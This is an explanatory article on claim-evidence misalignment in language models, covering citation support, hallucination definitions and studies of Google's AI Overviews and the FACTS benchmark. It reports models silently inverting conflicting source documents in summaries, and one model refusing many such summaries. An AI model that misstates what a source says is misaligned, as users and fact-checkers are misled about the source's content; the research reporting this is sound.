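# Claim-evidence misalignment in large language models

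## Claims, evidence and support

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and many of them now attach sources to their answers. The sources bring in a problem that is separate from whether the answers are true. An answer can be correct while the page beside it concerns something else, or justifies only a weaker statement, or leaves the user's question open, or played no part in producing the answer. Claim-evidence misalignment is a name for this family of failures: a poor fit between what a model states and the evidence that comes with the statement. (In AI safety, "misalignment" usually refers to a system with the wrong goals. Goals have nothing to do with it here.)

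### How a model comes to answer with evidence

Without outside material, a model answers from parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) compare this to a closed-book setting in *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of AI tools for legal research. If asked for the year of an obscure court case, the model may give a year that merely looks realistic. In retrieval-augmented generation, the open-book alternative, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model along with the question.

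Current products leave more of this to the model. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude decides from the user's prompt whether to search, and Anthropic's servers run the search and return the results. This cycle can repeat several times before Claude gives a final answer with cited sources. Google describes a similar process for Gemini, which writes its own search queries. A search is one kind of tool call, a request the model sends to outside software, which returns output for the model to use. Developers can also supply their own documents, either through a tool or directly in the prompt, and Anthropic then attaches citations to the parts of the answer that draw on them.

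In Google's format, an attached citation links a segment of the answer, marked by start and end positions, to one or more web sources. The link alone doesn't guarantee that a source supports the segment, though readers tend to assume it does.

Systems also differ in when they obtain evidence. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed 134 papers on generating text with evidence. Among the approaches that use outside sources, 58% retrieve documents before the model writes, 20% rely on evidence that the user puts in the prompt, and 4% retrieve during writing. The remaining 18% have the model write first and look for sources afterwards, so a source can't have influenced the first version of the claim, even if it supports the claim well.

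### Claim, grounds and warrant

A claim is a statement the model presents as true. Evidence is the text, data or tool output that is given to justify a claim, or that the model had available when it made the claim. Evidence supports a claim when it gives adequate reason to accept the claim as stated. The exact wording matters because evidence that is adequate for "some patients improved" can be inadequate for "patients improve".

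The philosopher Stephen Toulmin analyzed how evidence supports a claim in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, retells the book's best-known example, in which someone claims that Harry is a British subject. Asked "What have you got to go on?", the person answers that Harry was born in Bermuda. This fact is the grounds, which Toulmin originally called "data" (*Toulmin's Warrants*, 2002). Asked "How do you get there?", the person has to give a general rule, here that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. Toulmin called this rule the warrant. Since the rule has exceptions, the claim needs a qualifier, so that Harry is *presumably* a British subject. The backing shows why the rule holds (here, the nationality statutes), and the rebuttal names the exceptions, such as Harry's parents being aliens.

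Suppose that they were, and that Harry became a British subject years later by naturalisation. It is true that he was born in Bermuda and that he is a British subject, but the first fact is no longer a reason to believe the second, because the rule that connected them doesn't apply to a man with parents like his. A fact-checker who looked up the two statements separately would find nothing wrong.

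People often leave the warrant unstated, so this failure is easy to miss. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for laying out arguments in Toulmin's parts, gives the example of a city debating protected bike lanes. The grounds are that streets with such lanes have fewer cyclist injuries, and the warrant is that safer infrastructure reduces crash risk. A critic can accept the injury figures and still dispute the step from them to the claim, perhaps because the city put its existing lanes on streets that were already quiet. Another critic might only want the claim narrowed to busy corridors.

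The same gap appears in automated fact-checking, where a system labels a claim as supported and cites text as evidence. Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, found that the label is often right while the cited text fails to establish the claim. The text may be on the right topic but have the wrong date. Or each document may cover one piece of the claim, but the documents together don't describe a single event. In one of their tests, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, got 67.4% of its verdicts right. Yet when it labelled a claim as supported, the text it cited established the claim only 29.7% of the time, according to an automatic check. Dey and Collomosse use "warrant" for the cited text, which is closer to what Toulmin meant by grounds. Toulmin used "warrant" for the rule that connects the grounds to the claim, and that sense is more useful for locating what went wrong.

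### The "according to" test

Toulmin's scheme shows where support can fail, but it doesn't give a procedure for deciding whether a given page supports a given sentence. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes one, called Attributable to Identified Sources. A statement *s* is attributable to a set of passages *P* if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*".

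A statement has to be interpretable on its own once the hearer knows the date. "He was 25 years old" must therefore first become something like "George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out". The source passage in this example doesn't state Harrison's age, but it gives his birth date, February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968. The statement still counts as supported because a hearer can work out his age from the two dates.

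Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to apply the test strictly and to assume nothing beyond the text. An output fails if even one phrase is misleading, leaves out context or slightly changes a detail. The annotators had to judge whether the output was understandable before they saw the source, because people who can see the source tend to fill in gaps charitably. The test deliberately does not measure truth, so an accurate report of a mistaken source passes.

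Whether a source supports a statement can depend on what a generic hearer is assumed to know. Rashkin and colleagues describe a source that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a statement that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The addition is easy, but the hearer must also know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures refer to the theatrical versions. Reasonable annotators could disagree about whether the source supports the statement.

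Entailment is a stricter standard that doesn't depend on a hearer. Evidence entails a claim when the claim must be true if the evidence is true. Dey and Collomosse require evidence to entail the full claim, which seems reasonable for fact-checking against a short passage but is too strict as a general standard. Toulmin thought that arguments which guarantee their conclusions are rare outside mathematics. In his own example, Harry's birth in Bermuda doesn't entail that he is British, but someone who concludes that he is *presumably* British has still reasoned well.

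### Kinds of support

If good evidence can fall short of entailment, a yes-or-no label will hide differences that matter to a reader. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, make this case with a report in which a fictional company, Acme, states "Total revenue reached $847.2 million". They asked four commercial systems for Acme's revenue in the second quarter of 2025 and got four different answers, all of which would pass an ordinary check. One system gave only the figure, another quoted the figure with the words around it, and a third rounded it to "over $847 million". The fourth wrote that revenue was US$847.2 million, treating "revenue" and "total revenue" as the same thing without saying so.

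They then imagine a user asking, "Is Acme doing well?" No single sentence in the report can settle this. The model has to combine several sentences into a verdict, which depends on criteria for "doing well" that the report doesn't contain. The model might choose revenue growth, for example, or the company's own phrases such as "strong performance".

Sarkar and colleagues suggest distinguishing at least these relations between a statement and its source:

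- Direct quotation repeats the source's words.
- Paraphrase restates them, with some risk of shifting the meaning.
- Deduction draws out what must be true if the source is. From "The cat sat on the mat" it follows that the cat is able to sit.
- Induction goes from the evidence to something it makes likely without guaranteeing, such as a general rule.
- Some support holds only with an added assumption. That an *animal* sat on the mat follows only if cats are animals.

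Sarkar and colleagues concede that the last category could include all the others, because almost any inference can be described as needing an unstated assumption. An assumption is worth showing when a reader might contest it. Many investors would dispute that rising revenue means a company is doing well, whereas nobody disputes that cats are animals. Sarkar and colleagues propose these categories but leave open whether annotators could apply them consistently.

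### An invented example

The passage below is invented, as are the drug and the trial.

> We randomly assigned 60 adults with chronic migraine to take either daltrexine or a placebo for 12 weeks. Both groups began with an average of 16 migraine days a month. In the final month the daltrexine group averaged 11 and the placebo group averaged 13. Four people taking daltrexine and one person taking the placebo dropped out because of nausea. We did not enrol anyone over 65.

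Here are four claims that a model might make with this passage as its source.

| Claim | Status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| In the final month of the trial, people taking daltrexine averaged two fewer migraine days than people taking the placebo. | Supported | 13 minus 11 is 2. |
| Daltrexine reduces migraine days in people with migraine. | Overstated | The trial covered 60 adults, all with chronic migraine and none over 65, for 12 weeks. |
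| Migraine is more common in women than in men. | True, but absent from the passage | The passage contains nothing about sex. |
| Nausea made more people quit the placebo than quit daltrexine. | False | The passage gives the opposite: four quit daltrexine and one quit the placebo. |

The supported claim is a deduction, like the one about Harrison's age. The overstated claim is an induction that goes too far, and could be fixed by saying that daltrexine *may* reduce migraine days in adults up to 65 with *chronic* migraine. Larger trials could still show that the original claim is true as written, but this passage isn't enough to establish it.

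A more tempting overstatement is that daltrexine cuts migraine days by five a month. Both numbers behind it, 16 and 11, are in the passage. But crediting daltrexine with all five days relies on the warrant that the treatment caused every change that happened during it, and the placebo figures undercut that warrant because the placebo group improved by three days without the drug. The claim that "daltrexine was well tolerated" has the same problem as the Acme example, because someone has to decide how much nausea is tolerable.

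### Names for the failure

"Claim-evidence misalignment" is a descriptive phrase rather than a settled term. Researchers have no agreed vocabulary for the subject, which is partly why Schreieder and colleagues describe the field as fragmented. Even the basic activity has several names. Of the papers in their survey, 75% call it citing evidence, 62% attributing and 13% quoting, and some use more than one term.

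Magesh and colleagues call a correct answer *ungrounded* if its key statements have no citation, and *misgrounded* if the cited source is misread or doesn't apply. Claims that a checker can't find in the evidence are commonly called *unsupported*, or "extrapolatory" in one set of labels that Sarkar and colleagues mention. Summarisation researchers have long used *unfaithful* for content that the source doesn't express. *FinReasoning* (2026), a benchmark for financial research reports, uses the category "correct answer with evidence mismatch" for right answers with wrong data references. This was the most common failure in the benchmark's data-alignment track, at 32.24% of all samples.

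In computer science, "grounded" usually means that an answer sticks to the documents the model received, whether or not they were the right documents. Magesh and colleagues also require the documents to be the law that governs the question, so an answer can be grounded in the usual sense but misgrounded in theirs. "Unfaithful" can also describe an answer whose displayed source or reasoning isn't what produced it, even if the claim matches its source.

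### Four questions

Four questions separate the failures more reliably than the names do.

1. Does the evidence support the claim? A model that cites the daltrexine trial for the higher rate of migraine in women fails here, although the claim is true.
2. Does the evidence support a claim this strong? The trial gives some reason to think daltrexine helps adults with chronic migraine. It doesn't justify the same statement about everyone with migraine.
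3. Does the evidence settle the question? A user asks whether daltrexine would help her 70-year-old father. The model can describe the trial accurately in every detail, and a "yes" would still be premature, because the trial enrolled nobody his age.
4. Did the evidence produce the answer? A model might have learned the result in training, written it down from parametric knowledge and attached the passage afterwards. The sentence and the citation would look the same either way.

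By comparing the answer with the passage, a reader can assess whether the passage supports the answer, how strongly, and whether the question is settled. The reader can't tell from the text alone whether the passage led the model to give that answer. Finding out requires an experiment on the model, such as removing the passage and asking again.

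## Unsupported is not the same as false

A claim can be true or false whether or not the evidence supports it, though truth and support are easy to confuse. Real systems have produced all four combinations.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) compares several early language models' summaries of a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One model wrote that Goldsmith "has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election", which is true and which the article supports. Another model placed the election in 2016. The year is right, but the article doesn't give it, so the model presumably learned it in training.

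The other two come from Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers at the top of Google's results page. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a syndicated New York Times article, describes both. The podcast host Thomas Germain published a blog post saying he had won a hot-dog-eating championship that never took place. A day later, Google ranked him first among tech journalists known for competitive eating and cited his victory. In the other case, an overview stated that there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but linked to the Hall of Fame's website, which lists him as a member.

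| | The source supports the claim | The source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | Goldsmith is a candidate for mayor of London. | The election is in 2016. (The article gives no year.) |
| **False** | Germain won a hot-dog-eating championship. (His own hoax post is the source.) | There is no record of Ma's induction. (The linked website lists him.) |

The hot-dog answer passes the "according to" test of Rashkin and colleagues because it reports its source accurately. An AI Overview's answer about Bob Marley's home is harder to classify. It said the home became a museum in 1987, when the correct year is 1986, and one of its three links led to a Wikipedia page containing both years. Because the page contradicts itself, it is weak evidence for either date.

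A single sentence can also contain claims that belong in different cells. The summary that gave the correct year also referred to a "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin" who wanted to be Labour's candidate, and no such MP exists. Checkers therefore often split an answer into atomic claims, which are single assertions that they can assess one at a time.

True but unsupported claims can come from memory, a lucky guess or a bad inference that happens to reach a true conclusion. A reader who has only the article can't tell such a claim from an invention. The year 2016 is correct, for example, but nothing in the BBC text distinguishes it from a wrong year that the model might have made up.

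### What "hallucination" has meant

Researchers usually discuss these cases under the heading of hallucination, but they define the word in several ways. Maynez and colleagues apply it to any part of a summary that the article doesn't support. An *intrinsic* hallucination misrepresents something in the article, as when one model called Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London. An *extrinsic* hallucination adds something that a reader couldn't infer from the article, such as the year of the election. If the hallucinated content is true, they call it a *factual* hallucination, and they accept it when it improves the summary, much as a good sports report draws on the writer's knowledge of the game. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) keeps the term and makes the same allowance.

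*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) categorizes hallucinations differently because chatbots often answer without any source document. *Factuality hallucination* contradicts real-world facts or can't be verified against them. One example in the survey is the claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. *Faithfulness hallucination* departs from the user's instructions, the supplied context or the answer's own logic.

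A true claim with no support has no clear place in this scheme. It isn't a factuality hallucination, because it is true and someone could verify it. The nearest label is "context inconsistency", a kind of faithfulness hallucination, but the main example of that is a model contradicting its context by putting the source of the Nile in a mountain range instead of the Great Lakes region. But elsewhere in the survey, Huang and colleagues use the same label for a model that assumes a nurse is a woman when the context doesn't mention gender. This suggests that an unsupported addition counts as a hallucination even if it is correct.

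Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) object in *HalluLens*, a benchmark from Meta, that Huang and colleagues confuse hallucination with factuality. They drop factuality from the definition of hallucination and compare the output only with what the model had access to. Intrinsic hallucinations are inconsistent with the input, and extrinsic ones are inconsistent with the training data. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023. If a user asks it in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics were held and it answers "Tokyo", it is wrong but not hallucinating. If the user supplies a document in which the 2024 Games took place on Mars and asks where they were held according to the document, the answer "Paris" is an intrinsic hallucination, although it matches the facts.

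Under these definitions, a true claim that cites an irrelevant page may or may not count as a hallucination. It fits intrinsic hallucination, which includes content that the input doesn't support. But if the model learned the claim in training, the claim is consistent with the training data, so Bang and colleagues wouldn't count it as extrinsic hallucination. A reader could hardly check this, because few people can inspect a model's training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) attributes a more usable definition to Augenstein and colleagues (2024), who ask whether the response matches the evidence that the model was *supposed* to use. For an answer with citations, that would be the cited pages.

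### The case for a separate measure

Whatever the label, there is an argument for scoring support separately from truth. It has three premises:

1. A claim can be true although the evidence offered for it doesn't support it.
2. When researchers measure truth and support, the two rates move separately.
3. Fixing one doesn't reliably fix the other.

A claim can be true without being supported, and the year of the London election is an example. Support is a relation between a claim and particular evidence. Even if every true claim has support somewhere, if only in the training data, a good source elsewhere doesn't help a reader who is looking at a bad one.

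The premise about rates matters more. If unsupported claims were nearly always false, people would learn little from a support score that they couldn't learn from an accuracy score. The results of Maynez and colleagues partly suggest that this is the case. Their annotators checked one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Between 73% and 79% of each system's summaries contained a hallucination, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations, which add information not found in the article, were wrong.

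The same annotators checked the journalists' summaries and found unsupported content in 77% of them, almost the same rate as in the systems' summaries. Each journalist's "summary" was the article's opening sentence, which often had facts that the rest of the article didn't repeat. Maynez and colleagues presumed that these sentences were true and didn't fact-check them. If they were right, the unsupported content was mostly true in the journalists' summaries and mostly false in the systems', a difference that a support score alone would not have shown.

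### Google's AI Overviews

The systems in that study are long obsolete. More recently, the AI startup Oumi tested AI Overviews at the request of The New York Times. Webb (2026) describes the method in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. Oumi's software ran Google searches for questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of about 4,300 short factual questions, and saved each overview with the passages it linked to. GPT-5 compared the overview with the known answer, and Oumi's model, HallOumi++, checked each claim against the linked passages.

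Across 4,326 searches, the overviews' accuracy rose from 85% in October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote them, to 91% in February 2026, when Gemini 3 did. Oumi could assess support only where its software found every linked passage, which left 1,609 of the Gemini 3 overviews. About 91% of these gave the correct answer, but only 39% (630) were both correct and fully supported. Another 52% (842) gave the correct answer but made at least one claim that the linked passages didn't support.

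The Times also reported that the share of correct answers without full support had risen from 37% under Gemini 2 to 56% under Gemini 3. In Webb's chart, however, these figures are shares of *all* answers, and they cover only the 158 questions for which Oumi could check both versions. As shares of the correct answers, they are about 42% and 60%. On these questions, accuracy rose from 89% to 94%, while the share of answers that were correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. The sample is small, but the rise from 37% to 56% is more than three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

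This is weaker evidence than it looks that accuracy and support can move in opposite directions. Oumi scored correctness only on the fact that the question asked for, but scored support on every claim in the overview. If the question asked when a museum opened, an overview that gave the right year but named the wrong architect, without support, would be one of the 842. So Oumi did not show that the unsupported claims were true, and the 52% can't be used to estimate the "true but unsupported" cell.

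The result also looks worse than a count of individual claims would, because an overview counts as supported only if *every* claim in it has support. The overviews contained about three claims each, and the linked passages supported 67% of the claims. If Gemini 3 writes longer overviews than Gemini 2 did, each has more claims that could lack support, which could account for part of the rise. The passages supported about 68% of the claims in correct overviews and about half of those in incorrect ones, so accuracy and support are related, but only loosely.

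Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't resemble what people search for. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that OpenAI selected questions that at least one model had failed, which pushes error rates up. According to Webb, Google prefers its own fact-checked set, which has about a quarter of the questions. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two sets differ by no more than about 3 points, and leaves readers to decide whether Oumi should have tested Google's product on Google's data.

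The complaint about wrong reference answers affects the accuracy figures more than the support figures, because HallOumi++ compared claims with passages, not reference answers. The objection that SimpleQA is unlike ordinary searches is fair for both. The support figures also call for caution for other reasons. Oumi checked claims only against the linked fragment of each page, so another paragraph of the same page might have supported some claims it counted as unsupported. Its hand check of HallOumi++ covered a sample of only 25 accurate overviews. Oumi also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells a platform for building verification models like HallOumi++.

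### Grounding and knowledge in the FACTS benchmarks

If truth and support depend on different abilities, models should rank differently on tests of each. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the four tests in Google DeepMind's FACTS suite, two of which allow this comparison. In the grounding test, a model receives a document and a request, and is told to use only the document. A response fails if it contains a single unsupported claim or is too vague to be useful. The parametric test has 2,104 factual questions that the model must answer without looking anything up. Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five open models had all got wrong.

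The scores below are from December 2025, so the models are about a year old. The numbers in brackets are ranks among the 15 models tested.

| Model | Grounding | Parametric |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 (1) | 63.2 (2) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 (2) | 30.7 (9) |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 (3) | 55.8 (5) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 (4) | 76.4 (1) |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 (5) | 30.6 (10) |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 (10) | 58.6 (3) |
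| o3 | 36.2 (14) | 57.1 (4) |

OpenAI's o3 answered far more questions correctly from memory than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its answers stuck to a supplied document about half as often. Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between the parametric and grounding scores is about 0.28, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, the parametric score rose by 13 points while the grounding score fell by 5, the same pattern Oumi found in AI Overviews.

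Models get no credit on the parametric test for declining to answer, which could distort this comparison. GPT-5 mini declined about two thirds of the questions and scored 16.0, although it was right on about half of those it attempted. Scoring each model only on the questions it attempted raises the rank correlation to about 0.34, so willingness to guess explains little of the difference.

Another worry is that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 judged the grounding test, and models from their makers, Google and OpenAI, took the top four places. Favouritism can't fully explain the ranking, since OpenAI's o3 and o4 mini came last. But on 320 responses that people had also rated, the two judges were right only 76% and 72% of the time.

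FACTS shows that knowing things and sticking to a document are different skills. It doesn't show how often true claims within a single answer lack support, and Oumi's study doesn't quite show that either. Given both results, an accuracy score is very unlikely to be an adequate substitute for a support score.

### A model that corrects its source

Adding a correct year to a summary is harmless, but it is harder to judge a model that corrects a document's false claim without saying so. To test for this, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of short documents for *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. Each document reads like an account of a large scientific study, and the two in a pair differ only in the main conclusion, which agrees with what models generally accept in one and conflicts with it in the other. The researchers asked 22 model versions from eight families to summarise the documents,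 and another model judged whether each summary reported the conclusion as written. A summary that did so still passed if it added a clearly separate disclaimer.

The main measure, the FaithGap, is the percentage of summaries that are faithful when a source's conclusion agrees with the model's view, minus the percentage when it conflicts. A model whose summaries are faithful equally often in both cases scores zero. All the models scored above zero, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Larger models in a family tended to have larger gaps. For example, the gap was 7.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 26.1 points for the 70-billion-parameter version. On subjective topics, where models have no confident view, the gap was close to zero.

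The most worrying failure is what Zahraei and colleagues call silent inversion, in which the summary states the opposite of the document without any indication that it has done so. They traced it through the training of Tulu 3 70B, an open model with published intermediate versions. After learning from example answers, the model inverted 6.2% of the conflicting documents on safety-related topics. The next stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. After DPO, the model inverted 46.9% of them, while visible hedging rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

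The FaithGap counts such inversions together with failures that a reader would easily notice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, 32.3 points, but it refused to summarise 46.6% of the conflicting documents on safety-related topics and silently inverted only 1.3% of them. A refusal may be unhelpful, but it doesn't misreport anything. The documents' authoritative style also affects how often models silently invert them. When Zahraei and colleagues gave seven models 328 real posts containing health misinformation, the models misreported or refused 37% to 46% of them under a plain request. But only 2 of 4,592 responses, including those in which the models reasoned first, were silent inversions. Most of the failures were hedges, such as changing "confirmed" to "claims".

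A silent inversion is hard to place in the two-by-two table. Suppose a document reports that a vaccine causes a disease, and the summary reads "The study found that the vaccine does not cause the disease." The summary misstates the study's finding, although what it implies about the vaccine is true. When a claim is about its source, "unsupported" and "false" mean nearly the same thing, so the table can separate them only for claims about the world. Users who ask what a document claims, perhaps because they are fact-checkers collecting false claims, want a report of the source, and for them the corrected summary is wrong.

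Zahraei and colleagues argue that this failure is distinct from hallucination, which they define as making up content absent from the source. They cite Maynez and colleagues, among others, for this definition, but Maynez and colleagues' 2020 definition is broader. It also covers summaries that misrepresent content that is in the document, so a silent inversion would be an intrinsic hallucination. The cause is new, however. The models reported the agreeing documents almost perfectly, so their failures on conflicting ones don't come from an inability to summarise.

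### Different remedies

Bang and colleagues argue that hallucination and factual error need different treatment. Training a model to decline when it is unsure prevents some fabrications but doesn't give it the knowledge it lacks, which retrieval supplies.

Making a claim supported doesn't reliably make it true, or vice versa. This is clearest for claims that are true but unsupported, or supported but false. The model already has the fact about 2016, so the system needs a page that gives the date. The hot-dog answer needs a better source, because a model that followed its sources more closely would only repeat the hoax more reliably. But many failures need only one fix. If Google's system had read the Hall of Fame's website correctly, its answer about Yo-Yo Ma would have been both true and supported. Bang and colleagues also concede that reducing hallucination will tend to improve factuality.

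The training experiments in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* show that a remedy for one problem can make the other worse. Zahraei and colleagues trained a small model with and without the data meant to make it safe. Without that data, its summaries on safety-related topics were 7.5 points more faithful after DPO, but its score on safety tests fell from 80.1 to 48.4.

They may not have to. In another experiment, the researchers changed the DPO data so that the preferred answer was a faithful summary of the conflicting document, and the FaithGap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. A summary can also report the false claim accurately and then add that it is false, but a prompt can easily rule this out by accident. When told to summarise faithfully and add no knowledge or opinion of its own, Gemma 3 12B stopped writing disclaimers, and its faithfulness on one group of safety topics fell by 26.3 points.

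### Is this just hallucination?

On some definitions, all of this is already called hallucination, and another name only adds clutter to a field with too many. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define hallucination as content that is "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence", which covers three of the four cells in the table. They also note that extrinsic hallucinations are often accurate. Their example is a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, which may be true but isn't in the reference text.

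Yet the same survey, despite defining hallucination more broadly than falsehood, distinguishes it from creativity on the grounds that hallucination violates accuracy. Most readers will also take "hallucination" to mean a false claim, and will assume that a system with few hallucinations is rarely wrong, or that a system with many is usually wrong. Oumi uses "hallucination" for any claim that the linked passages don't support. By that definition, a third of the claims in AI Overviews are hallucinations, although 91% of the overviews answered the question correctly.

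There is also a practical argument against treating *true* unsupported claims as a separate category. A checker who compares an answer with its source can't tell which unsupported claims are true, so they have to flag them all. It therefore makes more sense to score every claim for support first, then assess truth separately using other evidence. If a developer reports both scores, it hardly matters whether the first is called hallucination.

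The distinction between unsupported and false claims matters a good deal when there is only one score. In its article on the Oumi study, The Decoder points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro's "hallucination rate" is 38 points lower than its predecessor's in tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis uses the term for how often a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact, so the drop doesn't contradict Oumi's finding that support had got worse. A model could stop guessing altogether and still link its correct answers to pages that don't support them.

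## Citations to real sources that do not support the claim

A citation is correct when the source supports the claim beside it, which can only be judged if the source is real. Models also invent references with plausible titles or web addresses, but a reader can catch these by searching for them and finding nothing. To catch an incorrect citation to a real page, the reader has to read the page. A toolkit accompanying a study of AI news answers by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union lists "hallucinated sources or links" separately from inaccurate or unverifiable claims about sourcing.

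A dead link can make a real source look invented, because a reader who follows it finds nothing in either case. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-5 cited the Fifth National Climate Assessment, a real US government report, at an address that had gone offline in June 2025. By the paper's count, 2.1% to 15.5% of citations, depending on the model, led to addresses that no longer worked or never had.

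### Precision and recall

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, scored early AI search engines on two measures that many later studies use in some form. Human annotators read the answers along with the cited pages, and the scores come from their judgments:

- Citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ all statements that need support
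- Citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

Suppose a user asks about daltrexine, the invented migraine drug from earlier, and a search product gives this answer:

| Statement | Cited pages | Do they support it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. In the trial's final month, people taking daltrexine averaged two fewer migraine days than people taking the placebo. | Trial report | Yes |
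| 2. The trial enrolled nobody over 65, but the maker is planning a second trial for older people. | Trial report, press release | Only together |
| 3. Four people taking the drug dropped out because of nausea. | Trial report, magazine article on migraine diets | The report does, the article doesn't |
| 4. Migraine is more common in women than in men. | Trial report | No |
| 5. Daltrexine costs about $40 a month. | None | No |

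The citations fully support three of the five statements, so recall is 60%. Four of the six citations support their statements, so precision is 67%. Both citations for statement 2 count as supporting because it takes both to support the whole statement. Statement 4 is true, but it lowers both scores because its citation does not support it. Statement 5 lowers only recall because it has no citation, and the diet article lowers only precision.

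A system can easily raise either precision or recall by letting the other fall. If it wrote ten statements and cited a source for only one, it could have perfect precision but 10% recall. In 2023, Bing Chat had better precision than NeevaAI (89.5% against 72.0%) but worse recall (58.7% against 67.6%). On average, the engines that Liu and colleagues tested had a precision of 74.5% and a recall of 51.5%, so about half of the statements lacked full support.

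Gao, Yen and colleagues automated both measures the same year in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. They replaced the human annotators with a model that tests whether the cited passages entail the statement. This made it practical to score thousands of answers, and most of the larger studies since have used a model to check citations.

### Google's AI Overviews, claim by claim

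*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports on 55,393 searches that were trending in the United States, run over 40 days in March and April 2026. About half were on sport. Google answered 7,583 of the searches (13.7%) with an AI Overview. It did so for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest.

The software saved each overview and the text of its cited pages, typically about eight. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, then split the overviews into atomic claims, about 13 per overview, and compared each claim with all the pages its overview cited. It gave each of the 98,020 claims one of five labels.

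| Label | Share | Claim in the overview | Cited pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*. | One page states this directly. |
| Vague | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars should end around 10:30 p.m. | One page gives that time for the 2025 ceremony, and another gives the usual length. |
| Ambiguous | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is Dan Levy's 2024 debut as a feature director. | One page dates the film to 2023 and another to 2024. |
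| Incorrect | 2.7% | Artemis II is a crewed mission that orbits the Moon. | The spacecraft loops around the Moon without entering orbit. |
| Omitted | 7.0% | Tickets for Coachella 2026 are available on AXS. | No page mentions AXS. |

Xu and colleagues count the last three labels as unsupported, and together these cover 11.0% of claims. For 7.0% of all claims, no cited page addressed the claim. For another 4.1%, a cited page contradicted the claim or the cited pages conflicted with each other.

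Some of these boundaries are debatable. The Oscars claim counts as supported, but a strict annotator using the "according to" test might reject it, since last year's finishing time doesn't establish this year's. If every Vague claim counted as unsupported, the total would be 15.4%. But one of the two pages about *Good Grief* does support the date in the overview, and counting all Ambiguous claims as supported would lower the total to 9.6%.

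Xu and colleagues also had people check the claims Grok extracted and the labels it assigned. In a sample of 100 overviews, only 24 of the 1,379 extracted claims were faulty, but Grok missed 273 other facts, about one in six. Two annotators reviewed the labels on 100 claims, 20 with each label, and agreed with Grok on 98 after settling their own disagreements. In the other two, Grok's label was too favorable.

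The score is high, but 20 examples are too few to show much about 82,933 Clear claims. The annotators overturned one of the 20, and if the same share (5%) of all Clear claims were unsupported, the total would rise by about four points. It is also unclear how they checked the Omitted claims, because they compared each claim with the pages that Grok had matched to it, and Grok had instructions to match no pages to claims it labelled Omitted.

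Other errors made the overviews look worse than they were. The software skipped social media and video sites, which supplied 14.2% of the links, and about 60% of the Incorrect and Omitted claims came from overviews with at least one such link. If the skipped pages supported every one of those claims, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%, but that assumption is very generous because some of the claims contradict another page that the overview cited. In the Climate category, which consisted mostly of weather searches, only 48.2% of claims had support, largely because the forecasts had changed by the time the software saved the pages. Xu and colleagues therefore treat their combined figure for Incorrect and Omitted claims, 9.6%, as a ceiling. However, Grok's own mistakes made the overviews look better than they were, so the true figure could be higher.

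Citing more credible sources would not obviously make the claims better supported. Xu and colleagues used a published scale that rates the credibility of news sites and other domains from 0 to 1. The pages cited in the overviews averaged 0.73, against 0.65 for the ordinary results on the same search page. But the correlation between the credibility of the sources and the support for the claims was only about 0.045, close to none. The scale covered only about 60% of the cited links, and most of those were fairly credible, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen if Google cited much less credible sites.

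### Ten models with web search

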